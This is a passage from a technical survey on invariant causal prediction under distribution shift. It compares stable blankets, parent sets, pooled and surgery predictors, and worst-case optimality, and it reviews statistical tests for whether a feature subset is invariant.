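The third part can differ between environments even when the features are invariant, because a predictor may fit well where most source cases lie and badly where most target cases lie. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) bounds the fitting error in the target by the error in the source times the largest ratio of target to source density over the feature values. The bound is useless in the four-feature example because the ratio of two normal densities with different means has no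 upper limit.

In the linear model, we can calculate the fitting error directly. If we fit Y on X1 and X2 with an intercept, using n source cases, each of the three coefficients has an error variance of about 1/n. In the target, X1 and X2 each have a mean square of 1 + t², so the expected fitting error there is about (3 + 2t²)/n. With t = 3 and n = 1,000, this is 0.021, which is small next to the 2/3 that omission adds to the error. With n = 30, it would be about 0.7.

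Methods that enforce invariance can also lose information that the restriction allows them to keep. An extreme case is the intersection {1} that invariant causal prediction returns from the two sources, which has a target risk of 2 + t². *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in neural networks, which it calls over-invariance. In its simulation, networks trained with IRM and V-REx had access to eight invariant features but responded to some much more weakly than to others.

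### Log loss

The same comparison works for predictors that output a probability distribution. Log loss charges such a predictor minus the logarithm of the probability, or density, that it gave to the outcome that occurred. If S is invariant, the excess risk of the predictor that outputs the distribution of Y given X_S is

E_Q[log q(Y | X) − log q(Y | X_S)] = I_Q(Y; X_R | X_S),

where q is the target density and R contains the omitted features. The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much the omitted features still reveal about Y once X_S is known. For the full-feature predictor, the excess risk is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution of Y given X to the source version, E_Q[log q(Y | X) − log p(Y | X)].

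In the Gaussian example, the information lost by using a subset is half the logarithm of the ratio of its error variance to the full set's. This is ½ log(3/2), or 0.20, for {1,2,4} and ½ log 3, or 0.55, for {1,2}. The full set's excess log loss is t²/6, which reaches these values at t² = 1.22 and t² = 3.30, compared with crossovers at 1.5 and 6 for squared loss. The crossovers come earlier under log loss because the full set's predictive variance is only 1/3, so its errors are large relative to its predicted uncertainty and are penalised more heavily. The choice of loss can therefore change which predictor is better. At t = 2, for example, the full set has lower squared error than the parents but higher log loss.

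In a given target, the total information that the features carry about Y is fixed, and it equals what X_S provides plus what the remaining features add. The invariant set that leaves out the least information is therefore the one most informative about Y. Koyama and Yamaguchi generalise this objective by maximising mutual information with Y over all invariant functions of the features, rather than only over subsets.

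### Why some invariant sets are more accurate than others

The proof that the parents are invariant also showed that, once they are known, a set R of non-descendants reveals nothing more about Y. If the analyst observes every cause of Y, then

E[Y | X_PA, X_R] = E[Y | X_PA]

in every environment. Adding R to the parents therefore gains nothing in accuracy, however much data the analyst has.

Only descendants of Y can improve on the predictions made from its parents, because they carry information about the noise in Y. An invariant set can include only the stable descendants. Invariant sets that contain all the parents therefore differ in accuracy because of the stable children of Y they include, or the descendants of Y they use as proxies for those children, sometimes combined with the children's other parents.

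Kühne and colleagues prove a strong version of this result. In every environment that the graph allows, the stable-blanket predictor has a risk at least as low as that of any predictor that avoids the shifted children and their descendants, including the one that uses only the parents. This follows because the stable blanket gives the same prediction as the largest invariant set.

They also simulated a linear Gaussian system in which an opponent chose the shift. The full-feature predictor did well when the opponent could make only small changes, but its error rose sharply as larger changes were allowed. The errors of the other two predictors stayed constant, and the stable blanket had a lower error than the parents because it included one unshifted child. In a nonlinear version, the three predictors ranked the same, but those two errors were no longer perfectly constant.

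Stable children also reduce how much the decision about X3 matters. Suppose that there are k stable symptoms like X4 instead of one. The largest invariant set then has a risk of 1/(k + 1), and the full set has a risk of

1/(k + 2) + t²/(k + 2)².

The predictors with and without X3 have equal error when t² = (k + 2)/(k + 1), which is 2 with no stable symptom, 3/2 with one and 1.1 with nine. The break-even shift therefore changes little as stable symptoms are added, but the effect of X3 on the error shrinks quickly. With one stable symptom, using X3 lowers the error by 0.17 when t = 0 and raises it by 0.83 when t = 3. With nine, the reduction is 0.009 and the increase is 0.065.

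### When some causes are unobserved

The argument for leaving out non-descendants fails if a cause of Y is missing from the data. Let C be the observed parents and U the unobserved ones, and suppose that the mechanism P(Y | C, U) is the same everywhere. An analyst who sees only C works with

P_e(Y | C) = ∫ P(Y | C, u) P_e(u | C) du.

Only the second factor in the integral can depend on the environment e. If the hidden causes shift, the distribution of Y given its observed parents usually shifts too. This can happen even when U and C are independent, so it does not require the hidden confounding discussed earlier. The path E → U → Y remains open because we cannot condition on the hidden variable U.

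Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study what to do in this situation with a *proxy*, a feature that predicts Y because it carries information about an unobserved cause. In medicine, a laboratory measurement may be a proxy for a physiological state that nobody measures directly. Their example has a hidden cause C1, an observed cause C2 and a proxy X:

Y = C1 + C2 + noise, X = C1 − C2 + noise,

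where C1, C2 and both noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. X is not a descendant of Y. If C1 were observed, X would be useless, and the risk from the two causes would be 1. Without C1, the best predictor from C2 alone is C2 itself, with a risk of 2. But X + C2 is a noisy reading of C1, and the best guess of C1 from it is half its value. The predictor that uses both features is therefore

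C2 + (X + C2)/2 = 1.5 C2 + 0.5 X,

with a risk of 3/2. The proxy recovers half of the accuracy lost by not observing C1.

Now fit both predictors in this source and change one variable at a time in the target:

| Change in the target | Risk with C2 alone | Risk with C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3/2 |
| Mean of C1 rises by δ | 2 + δ² | 3/2 + δ²/4 |
| Noise of variance δ² added to C2 | 2 | 3/2 |
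| Noise of variance δ² added to X | 2 | 3/2 + δ²/4 |

A shift in the hidden cause raises both risks, but the risk of predicting from the observed parent alone rises four times as fast. No subset is invariant in this case, and the proxy becomes more valuable as the shift grows because it partly reflects the change in C1. If the proxy becomes noisier instead, {C2} is invariant and has lower risk than the pair once δ² exceeds 2. The proxy predictor has the same risk in the second and fourth rows, so whether to use it depends on the risk of the alternative.

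Zuo and Wang simulated these shifts with δ between 0 and 4, fitting each predictor on pooled data from 20 training environments per type of shift. Over 1,000 repetitions, the proxy lowered the error under shifts in C1 and C2, and raised it once X was noisy enough. Their analysis puts the break-even point, when the mean of C1 has not moved, at

Var(X) − Var(C2) = 2/β,

where β is the weight on X. With β = 1/2 this gives the value δ² = 2 found above. Sources in which X is already noisy lead to a smaller weight and a later break-even point. If β were 0.4, for instance, the proxy would help until δ² = 3. Zuo and Wang conclude that no single set of features is best for every shift, and they propose choosing the set separately for each target.

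Xiang makes a similar point about graphs with hidden variables, where an analyst may have to compensate for unmeasured features by using others that have no direct connection to Y. The advice to predict from causes alone is therefore weakest when some causes are unrecorded, which is probably normal in medicine and social science.

### Average performance over many targets

So far the target has been fixed. An analyst who will face many targets may care more about the average risk, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare the two approaches on that basis. In their model, Y is a linear function of its parents plus noise of variance σ², and there is one other feature, a child of Y:

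Z = γY + noise.

Only the coefficient γ differs between environments, and its source and target values are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance Σ². The invariant predictor uses only the parents and has risk σ² in every target. The pooled predictor also uses Z.

If μ = 0, the pooled predictor's risk, averaged over targets, is provably never below σ². Z is then positively related to Y in some environments and negatively in others, and it is useless on average. The pooled regression gives Z weight only because the source coefficients happen not to average exactly zero, and that weight increases error in new environments. In 10,000 simulations with two source environments, pooling had a higher average error than the invariant predictor, and its error grew with Σ².

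If μ is not zero, Z is informative on average, and pooling wins when the environments are similar enough. For fixed source coefficients, the invariant predictor wins once Σ² passes a threshold that depends on μ. The skin-cancer variables give a simple case. Take X1 and X2 as the parents, drop X4, let X3 be Z, and suppose that the source has γ = 1. The source predictor is (X1 + X2 + X3)/2. If target values of γ have mean 1 and variance Σ², its average risk is

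1/2 + (3/4)Σ².

Predicting from the parents alone gives a risk of 1, so the full set has lower risk when Σ² is below 2/3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.8 in γ.

This threshold depends on having few sources. Suppose instead that the analyst can pool a very large number of environments drawn from the same distribution as the targets. The regression then gives X3 a weight of 1/(3Σ² + 2), and the average risk is

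1 − 1/(3Σ² + 2).

This average risk is below 1 for every Σ², because the pooled predictor minimises the average risk over sources that represent the targets, and a zero weight on X3 was possible. With Σ² = 4, the predictor fitted on a single source has an average risk of 3.5, compared with 0.93 for the one fitted on many. Pooling many representative environments therefore beats the invariant set on average without any test for invariance, because the fitted predictor gives an unstable feature little weight.

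However, the pooled predictor can still do badly on individual targets. With Σ² = 4 and many sources, its risk is 2.21 on a target with γ = −5, three standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1 for the predictor that uses only the parents. The invariant predictor's risk is the same for every target in this model, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out. An analyst who expects targets like the sources, and can tolerate an occasional failure, has little reason to give up the pooled predictor's average accuracy. The case for the restriction is stronger when there are few sources, when the target may lie outside their range, or when a single failure would be very harmful.

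## Choosing among invariant subsets for the worst case

An invariant predictor can be less accurate on average and still suit someone who cannot afford a single bad failure. The usual way to express that preference is to judge a predictor h by its *worst-case risk*, the largest risk it incurs over a stated family F of possible targets:

R_F(h) = max R_e(h) over all environments e in F.

A predictor is *worst-case optimal* over F if no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk. Which predictor is optimal depends heavily on F. The full-feature predictor is optimal if F contains only one source. If F contains every conceivable target, no predictor does well on all of them.

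### The adversarial theorem

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for any source-invariant set S. Let f_S be the predictor E[Y | X_S] learned from the sources, and let F_S contain every target in which Y has the same distribution given X_S as in the sources, however else the features change. Then f_S has the lowest worst-case loss over F_S, even among predictors that use features outside S. The main theorem covers linear predictors, and an appendix extends it to continuous functions. Kühne and colleagues extend it to binary outcomes and to any loss for which the mean is the best prediction.

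The proof is short. Take any target Q in F_S and any competing predictor f. Build a second target Q′ in which X_S and Y have the same joint distribution as in Q, while the other features keep their own distribution but become independent of X_S and Y. The distribution of Y given X_S has not changed, so Q′ also belongs to F_S. In Q′ the other features are pure noise, which means that f cannot beat f_S there. And since f_S ignores those features, its risk is the same in both targets:

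R_Q′(f) ≥ R_Q′(f_S) = R_Q(f_S).

So for every target Q, the competitor's risk somewhere in the family is at least as high as the risk of f_S in Q. The competitor's worst-case risk therefore cannot be lower than that of f_S.

In the four-feature example, the theorem applies to both {1,2} and {1,2,4}. The predictor from {1,2} has a risk of 1 on every target in its family, and the predictor from {1,2,4} has a risk of 1/2 on every target in its own. These two risks are maxima over different sets of targets, so we can't conclude from them that {1,2,4} is better.

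The family for {1,2} includes a target in which X4 becomes independent noise, with the same variance of 4 as in the source, and nothing else changes. The predictor (X1 + X2 + X4)/2 then has a risk of 2.5, while X1 + X2 still has a risk of 1. The family for {1,2,4} includes targets that are just as hard for {1,2}. In one of them, X4 rises by an amount s and Y rises by s/2, so X1 + X2 is too low by s/2 on average. No change to the features could produce that target, because X4 is an effect of Y and not a cause. The theorem does not use the graph, so its guarantee also covers shifts that cannot happen.

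The worst-case optimality result even covers predictors that fail in the target. When the two sources differ only in X1, all eight sets containing X1 are source-invariant, and each of the eight predictors is worst-case optimal over its own family of target distributions. One is the full-feature predictor, whose family allows ordinary covariate shift but excludes any target where X3 has shifted. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state that invariance in the target is an assumption that cannot be tested with source data. Ranking the sets requires a single family, fixed before any set is chosen.

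### One family for every predictor

Kühne and colleagues define the family of targets by a causal graph and a shift set, the variables whose equations may change. The equations for Y and the other features stay the same. In the example, the shift set is X1, X2 and X3, whose equations may change in any way. Both {1,2} and {1,2,4} are invariant throughout this family, so their risks of 1 and 1/2 now refer to the same targets, and {1,2,4}, with the lower risk, is better.

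This is an instance of a general result. In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced the stable blanket and proved that it gives the lowest mean squared error among regressions that generalise to new environments. The newer result of Kühne and colleagues, used above, is stronger because it holds in each environment separately. The stable blanket therefore never has a higher error than the parents, or than any other predictor that avoids the shifted children of Y and their descendants, for any family of environments and any weighting of them.

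Hidden common causes weaken this guarantee, since there may be no single stable blanket. Kühne and colleagues use Xiang's construction of stable frontiers to show that, once the analyst has chosen which features to drop, the corresponding frontier has the lowest risk in every environment among predictors that use only the remaining features. The comparison with the parents then also requires the set of parents to be invariant, which a hidden cause can prevent.

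### When ignoring the shifted children is optimal

A predictor that uses a shifted child can outperform the stable blanket in mild targets. With no shift, the full-feature predictor in the example has a risk of 1/3, against 1/2 for the stable blanket. Proving that the stable blanket is worst-case optimal among *all* predictors therefore requires some targets harsh enough to remove that advantage. Kühne and colleagues give two sufficient conditions.

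The more general condition requires every environment e to have a partner e′ in the family. The features in the stable blanket must have the same distribution in e and e′, and in e′ the shifted children of Y and their descendants must add no information about Y given the other features. The partner plays the same role as Q′ in the earlier proof, because no competitor can have lower risk than the stable blanket in e′, and the stable blanket has the same risk in e′ as in e. Rojas-Carulla's family contains such a partner by definition, but here one has to check that the assumed shifts can produce it.

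The other condition implies the general one and is easier to check. It has two parts:

- every child of Y that is downstream of a shifted child is itself shifted;
- for every environment in the family, there is another that replaces all the shifted children with independent noise and changes nothing else.

Kühne and colleagues suggest that this is plausible in medicine if the effects of a disease are separate sensor readings or questionnaire answers, and changing one does not affect the others. The family must also include a case where all the vulnerable readings become uninformative at once, but such cases need not make up most of it.

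In the four-feature example, X3 has no descendants, so the first part holds. If the family includes targets in which X3 is pure noise, {1,2,4} is worst-case optimal with a risk of 1/2. It is also enough for the family to come arbitrarily close to that. Suppose that the error variance of X3 can rise from 1 to 1 + v. Someone who knew v could achieve a risk of

1/(2 + 1/(1 + v)),

which is 0.333 at v = 0, 0.476 at v = 9 and 0.498 at v = 99. If v has no upper limit, no predictor can guarantee less than 1/2. But if v is at most 3, giving X3 a weight of 1/9 and sharing the rest equally between X1 + X2 and X4 guarantees 0.444. The case for dropping X3 completely therefore depends on shifts of unlimited size.

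### Stable combinations of unstable features

It also depends on the shifts being free to vary separately. In the target as originally defined, X1, X2 and X3 all rise by the same amount t. An analyst who knows this can remove the shift from X3 by subtracting the average of X1 and X2:

X3 − (X1 + X2)/2 = Y + U3 − (U1 + U2)/2.

This is a reading of Y with an error variance of 3/2, whatever the value of t. Combining it with the readings X1 + X2 and X4, in proportion to their precision, gives the predictor

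(X1 + X2)/4 + X3/4 + 3X4/8.

Its risk is 3/8 for every t, lower than the 1/2 of the best invariant subset. It uses all four features even though the set {1,2,3,4} is not invariant.

The advantage disappears if X3 shifts far enough on its own. If X3 rises by t in a later target while X1 and X2 stay the same, the prediction is too high by t/4 on average, and the risk is 3/8 + t²/16, which exceeds 1/2 when t² > 2.

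Kühne and colleagues construct a similar case to argue for subsets over more flexible invariant functions. One feature is Y plus a shift and noise, and the other is the same shift plus separate noise. The difference between the features passes several tests of invariance in the source environments, including the criterion behind IRM, and predicting from it lowers the risk from 1 to 2/3. If the feature that contained Y becomes pure noise, the same predictor has a risk above 1. Kühne and colleagues accept that functions can be preferable if the analyst knows what kind of shift to expect. But subsets need weaker assumptions, and it is easier to verify that a predictor ignores a forbidden feature if it never receives that feature.

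### A stable blanket that discards too much

The stable blanket can do very badly without the requirement about children downstream of a shifted child. Kühne and colleagues give an example with two features, X1 and X2, and an outcome Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. X2 is also 0 or 1, and its dependence on Y can differ in any way between environments. X1 equals Y when X2 = 0 and differs from Y with probability p when X2 = 1.

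```
   E ----> X2 <---- Y
            |       |
            v       |
            X1 <----+
```

X2 is a shifted child of Y, and X1 is a descendant of X2, so the stable blanket excludes both and is empty. Its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2. Its risk under the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is therefore 0.25 in every environment.

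Take p = 0.1 and consider a predictor that simply trusts X1. When X2 = 0, it predicts Y = X1 with certainty and is always right. When X2 = 1, it gives a probability of 0.9 to the value that X1 shows. The copy is right 90% of the time, so the average squared error is then

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The overall risk is 0.09 times the probability that X2 = 1, and so it is at most 0.09 in every environment.

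The pair {X1, X2} is still not invariant. If X2 = 1 occurs mainly when Y = 1, then observing X2 = 1 is evidence that Y = 1, and the probability of 0.9 is no longer exactly right. But the chance of a copying error is the same in every environment, which limits how much worse the predictions can get. Choosing only among invariant subsets means giving up a very good predictor because its probabilities are slightly wrong in some environments.

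For squared loss, Kühne and colleagues prove that for every graph with an unshifted child of Y downstream of a shifted child, there is a model in which another predictor beats the stable blanket in every environment. Every graph also has a model in which the stable blanket is optimal, such as one where the parents determine Y exactly. For graphs with such an unshifted child, one therefore needs to know the strengths of the relationships as well as the arrows to tell whether the stable blanket is optimal.

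### Predicting as if someone had set the shifted features

The predictor that relies on X1 belongs to a class that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, developed for cases where invariant subsets carry too little information. Their example is diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking is not recorded, but it raises the risk of cancer and also makes doctors more likely to prescribe aspirin, by an amount that differs between hospitals. The relationship between aspirin use and smoking therefore differs between hospitals. The relationship between chest pain and cancer does too, because it depends on who takes aspirin, so the only invariant subset is the empty one.

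Their *surgery* predictor uses both features. It treats aspirin use as if someone had set it from outside, which removes the arrows into it from smoking and from the hospital's policy. Writing T for cancer, C for chest pain, A for aspirin use and do(A) for the imagined intervention, the prediction is

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A).

Neither factor on the right involves the prescribing policy, so the prediction rule is the same in every hospital.

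To illustrate the gain, suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, and that chest pain affects 80% of cancer patients who don't take aspirin, 40% of cancer patients who do, and 10% of patients without cancer. For a patient with no chest pain, the rule gives a 2.4% probability of cancer if they don't take aspirin. If they do, it gives 6.9%, because the drug may be hiding the pain. The empty set would give every patient a 10% probability.

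In general, the method sets all the shifted features to their observed values by an imagined intervention and conditions on some of the unshifted ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, show that conditioning on every unshifted feature can give a higher worst-case risk than conditioning on none of them, even though each has a stable mechanism.

Kühne and colleagues provide a version with simple numbers, on the same graph as the coin example. Y is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When X2 = 0, the feature X1 is a coin flip that carries no information. When X2 = 1, it shows whether Y is at least 0. The surgery predictor that uses X1 therefore predicts 0 when X2 = 0. When X2 = 1, it predicts −1 if X1 = 0, and 1/2 if X1 = 1, since Y is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 under the imagined intervention. Its squared error depends on Y and X2 as follows:

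| Value of Y | Squared error when X2 = 0 | Squared error when X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

In the source, X2 = 1 is common when Y is −1 or 1 and rare when Y is 0, so X1 is usually informative when it is most useful. The predictor's risk there is 1/4, compared with 2/3 for always predicting 0. Suppose that in the target, X2 = 1 only when Y = 0. X1 is then informative only when using it makes the prediction worse. The predictor's risk rises to (1 + 1/4 + 1)/3 = 3/4, while always predicting 0 still has a risk of 2/3.

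This example has the same graph as the coin example, but here the surgery predictor has a higher worst-case risk than the empty set, 3/4 against 2/3. In the coin example its worst-case risk was lower, 0.09 against 0.25. Subbaswamy and colleagues choose among the possible conditioning sets by their error on held-out source data, and in this example that rule picks the surgery predictor despite its higher worst-case risk. As Kühne and colleagues acknowledge, the example lies outside the assumptions of the optimality theorems that accompany the method.

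Liu and colleagues also show that using all the unshifted features is optimal if Y has no arrow into a descendant of its shifted children, other than into those shifted children themselves. The easier condition for the stable blanket has the same graph requirement, and when it holds, the two predictors are the same. In the four-feature example, X4 is the only unshifted feature, and predicting Y from X4 with the other three set by intervention gives (X1 + X2 + X4)/2. X3 drops out because setting it by intervention breaks its link with Y. The condition can be tested with data from several environments if every shifted feature changes between at least two of them and faithfulness holds.

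### Estimating the worst case

When the graph condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case risk of each candidate subset directly. They allow the mechanisms of the shifted features to change arbitrarily and prove that risk is highest when each shifted feature is a deterministic function of its parents.

The table above shows why. Y is the only parent of X2 among the variables, so a new mechanism can set X2 separately for each value of Y. The overall risk is an average over the rows, so it is largest when X2 takes the value with the larger error in each row. Mixing the two values at random cannot raise a row's error above the larger of the two. The worst case is therefore X2 = 0 when Y is −1 or 1, and X2 = 1 when Y is 0, which is the target that gave 3/4. In the coin example with p = 0.1, the same calculation sets X2 = 1 for both values of Y and gives a risk of 0.09.

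Real problems have too many possible parent values for a table, so the method represents the harmful function as a neural network and trains it to maximise the predictor's error. The mechanisms of Y and the unshifted features stay as estimated from the sources. The analyst repeats this for each candidate set and selects the one with the lowest estimated worst-case risk. The estimate can be too low if training stops short of the true maximum. It can also be too pessimistic, because the family includes every possible mechanism for the shifted features, and most hospitals do not choose their policies to maximise a risk score's error.

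Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten training and ten test environments, repeated five times. In the setting where the graph condition failed, the largest error over the test environments averaged 1.079 for the subsets their method chose and 1.101 for those chosen by source validation error. That gap is small compared with the variation between repetitions, which was about 0.1 for the subsets chosen by validation error. The ordering of the candidates is more informative, because subsets with lower validation error tended to have higher maximum error in the test environments.

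Running a separate optimisation for every subset quickly takes too much computation. Many subsets give the same predictor, so Liu and colleagues group them. Two subsets are equivalent if they share some features that, once known, make all their other features uninformative about Y under the imagined intervention. Equivalent subsets have the same worst-case risk, so one optimisation per group is enough.

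The saving is large when 20 unshifted features form a chain, with each causing the next and the last causing Y. Given the feature in a subset that is closest to Y, those further back add no information about Y. The closest feature therefore determines the group, so the more than one million subsets fall into only 21 groups, counting the empty set.

To find the groups in a general graph, the algorithm starts with the neighbours of Y, which stay relevant whichever other features are included. For each choice of which neighbours to include, it works out the graph that relates Y to the remaining features and repeats the process on that graph. The number of groups grows only polynomially if the graph consists mostly of a few long chains, with few features that have more than two neighbours. In dense graphs it can grow exponentially. For a data set on Alzheimer's disease with 25 unshifted features,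 the algorithm reduced about 33.6 million subsets to 25,307 groups, and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours.

### When people respond to the predictor

People rarely try to maximise a predictor's error, but they do change their behaviour to get a more favourable prediction. Kühne and colleagues model this as a game. In their car-insurance example, the insurer publishes its formula, and customers then change the features they control to suit their own objective. The insurer's risk is the risk in the environment that the customers choose. Since that environment belongs to the family of possible targets, the worst-case risk over the family is an upper bound on the insurer's risk, whatever the customers' objective.

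The choice of features now affects which environment occurs, so a lower risk in each environment no longer guarantees a better result in the game. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents when the other player has either of two kinds of objective. The first is to maximise the insurer's error. The second is to maximise a payoff that changes linearly with the average prediction, minus a cost that depends on the customers' actions but not on the formula. The second applies, for example, when the premium is proportional to the predicted probability of a claim and customers weigh cheaper insurance against the price of safety equipment.

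The proof for the linear payoff uses the fact that, if S is invariant, the average of E[Y | X_S] in any environment equals the average of Y there. The stable blanket and the parents therefore give the same average prediction in every environment, although their predictions for individual customers differ. Customers with a linear payoff respond identically to both formulas, and in the environment they choose, the stable blanket's risk is no higher than the parents'.

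The argument fails if the payoff is not linear. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, one can think of X1 as a safety device that reduces the probability of a claim from 1/2 to 1/3, and of X2 as the device's log, which shows whether a claim occurred and is blank without the device. The parents are {X1} and the stable blanket is {X1, X2}. Suppose customers want the average *squared* prediction to be as small as possible.

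| Formula | Average squared prediction without the device | Average squared prediction with the device | Customers' choice | Insurer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 1/4 | 1/9 | device | 2/9 |
| Stable blanket | 1/4 | 1/3 | no device | 1/4 |

With the device installed, the stable-blanket formula would predict perfectly, but every prediction would be 0 or 1, and a prediction of 1 is costly to customers under a squared payoff. Customers therefore avoid the device, and the insurer predicts less accurately than it would have using the parents alone.

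Choosing a predictor for the worst case can also raise the actual risk when customers have no reason to bring that case about. In the earlier example from Kühne and colleagues, one feature is Y plus a shift and the other reveals the shift. If the shift is −1, the predictor that uses the difference has a risk of 2/3 in normal conditions and 4/3 if the feature carrying Y becomes noise. But that change also raises the average prediction from 0 to 1/3. Customers who want low predictions would not make it, so the actual risk is 2/3, compared with 1 for the stable blanket.

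People may also respond in ways that add arrows to the graph, for example by choosing one feature in light of another. The stable blanket from the original graph remains valid as long as these new responses create no cycles and do not depend on shifted children of Y, on descendants of those children, or newly on Y itself. Kühne and colleagues consider this condition realistic for changes people make before submitting an application. It is less realistic if people can try one change, see how the system responds and then try another.

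Lenders in the United States have faced applicants who raised their credit scores without changing how they repay. A person can be an authorised user of someone else's credit card without being liable for the debt, and scoring models have traditionally counted such accounts like the applicant's own. Some companies therefore charged applicants a fee to be added to a stranger's well-maintained account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that a single added account is enough to lift 28% of subprime borrowers, and 35% of those just below prime, into a better credit category.

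The credit-scoring company FICO announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorized-user accounts. It reduced their weight instead, after warnings that ignoring them might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts shared with a spouse. Dropping these accounts from the model makes no statistically detectable difference to overall accuracy, but it significantly reduces accuracy for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

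## Testing whether a subset is invariant

The results so far assume that the invariant subsets are known. In practice, an analyst must use data to decide whether the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all the sources for each subset S, usually with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that S is invariant, and the *p-value* is the probability, if that is true, of differences between sources at least as large as those in the data. The analyst rejects S if the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 0.05, and otherwise keeps S as a candidate.

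### One test on one subset

Peters and colleagues propose a quick test that needs only one regression per subset:

1. Pool the sources, regress Y on X_S and compute the residuals.
2. Use a t-test to compare the mean residual in each source with the mean in the others.
3. Use an F-test to compare the variances of the residuals in the same way.
4. Correct each p-value for the number of comparisons, then take twice the smaller of the two.

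Pooling is legitimate because, if S is invariant, the same regression holds in every source.

Suppose the sources in the four-feature example are two hospitals, and the only difference is that X3 reads 0.5 higher in the second. The set of all four features is then not invariant, because the best predictor gives X3 a weight of 1/3 in both hospitals but its intercept differs by 0.17. The pooled regression gives X3 a weight of 0.32, so its predictions are on average 0.16 higher in the second hospital, although the average of Y is the same in both. The residuals therefore average 0.08 in the first hospital and −0.08 in the second.

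With 100 patients per hospital, the standard error of this difference is 0.082. If the observed difference equals its expected value, the t statistic is 1.96 and the p-value is 0.05. Doubling the p-value gives 0.10, so the analyst keeps the set. With 400 patients per hospital and the same observed difference, the standard error halves, the doubled p-value is about 0.0002, and the analyst rejects the set. The test's *power* against this shift, which is how often it rejects the full set over repeated samples, is about 40% with 100 patients per hospital and about 96% with 400. The set {1,2,4} is invariant, and the test rejects it about 5% of the time at either sample size.

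### What each kind of test can miss

A residual test can miss a change in slope however much data there is. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Y equals a cause A plus noise, and B equals A plus separate noise. The variance of A rises from 1 in the first environment to 4 in the second, while the variance of the noise in B falls from 4 to 1. The slope of Y on B is 1/5 in the first environment and 4/5 in the second. Pooling the environments gives a slope of 1/2, and the residuals from that fit have exactly the same distribution in both, so the test accepts {B}. The lowest error achievable with B is also the same in both environments, so only the slopes show the instability.

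Peters and colleagues also give a slower test that can detect this. For each source, it fits the regression on the other sources, predicts the outcomes in the one left out, and checks whether the errors are larger than sampling variation would explain. This is a Chow test, which assumes Gaussian errors. Because it looks for any pattern of errors, it has little power to detect a simple one. In the two-hospital example with 100 patients each, its power is only about 8%. Adding an indicator for the second hospital to the regression and testing its coefficient gives a power of about 50%, but that test looks only for a change in the intercept.

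Comparing coefficients alone isn't enough either. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a feature that is an effect of Y has a regression slope of 1/2 in both environments, but the mean squared error is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. EILLS, a method that checks only the coefficients, often selected this feature in simulations of a slightly perturbed version with 500 cases per environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a score that adds up the squared differences between environments in both coefficients and errors. They set the threshold for their tests with a *multiplier bootstrap*, which randomly reweights the data to estimate how much the score varies by chance.

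The score still cannot detect a change that affects only the shape of the distribution, and it can reject an invariant set when the relationship is curved. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) extends the approach to curved relationships, for example by comparing conditional quantiles, but notes that this makes the rate of false rejections harder to guarantee.

A more general approach tests whether Y is independent of the environment label E given X_S. Shah and Peters (2018) introduce one such test, the *generalised covariance measure*, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. It uses two regressions of any kind, one predicting Y from X_S and the other predicting E from X_S. The test multiplies each case's two residuals and checks whether the products average zero. Its false-rejection rate is correct in large samples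 if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size, and some milder conditions hold.

The measure detects only differences in the mean of Y that do not cancel when averaged over X_S. It would miss the instability of {B}, because the gap between the two regression lines is positive for positive B and equally negative for negative B. It would also miss a change in the spread of Y around an unchanged mean. Shah and Peters suggest applying the test to several functions of the variables at once, which can reveal such differences if the analyst chooses suitable functions without looking at the data.

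Kernel methods can compare the whole distribution of Y given X_S across environments. Patel represents this distribution in each environment by an operator called a *conditional mean embedding*. How much of the distribution it encodes depends on the kernel, the function that measures similarity between values of Y. With a Gaussian kernel, equal embeddings imply equal distributions, but with a linear kernel they imply only equal means.

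*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) traces false rejections by a popular kernel test mainly to errors in estimating the embeddings. It also shows that the test needs a well-chosen kernel on the conditioning features to have good power, but choosing the kernel for power tends to increase false rejections. The generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of this test.

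One can also compare the joint distribution of X_S and Y across environments, but *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-sample test may then reject only because the feature distributions differ. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) correct for this by weighting each case in the second sample by the ratio of the two feature densities at its value of X_S. The weighted features then have the same distribution as those in the first sample, so any remaining difference must be in the distribution of Y given X_S. This requires a good estimate of the ratio, which is hard to get when one environment has few cases.

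### Why no test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters prove that this difficulty is unavoidable when the conditioning features are continuous. If a test rejects invariant sets at most 5% of the time under every continuous distribution, its power against any alternative is at most 5% at every sample size, no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

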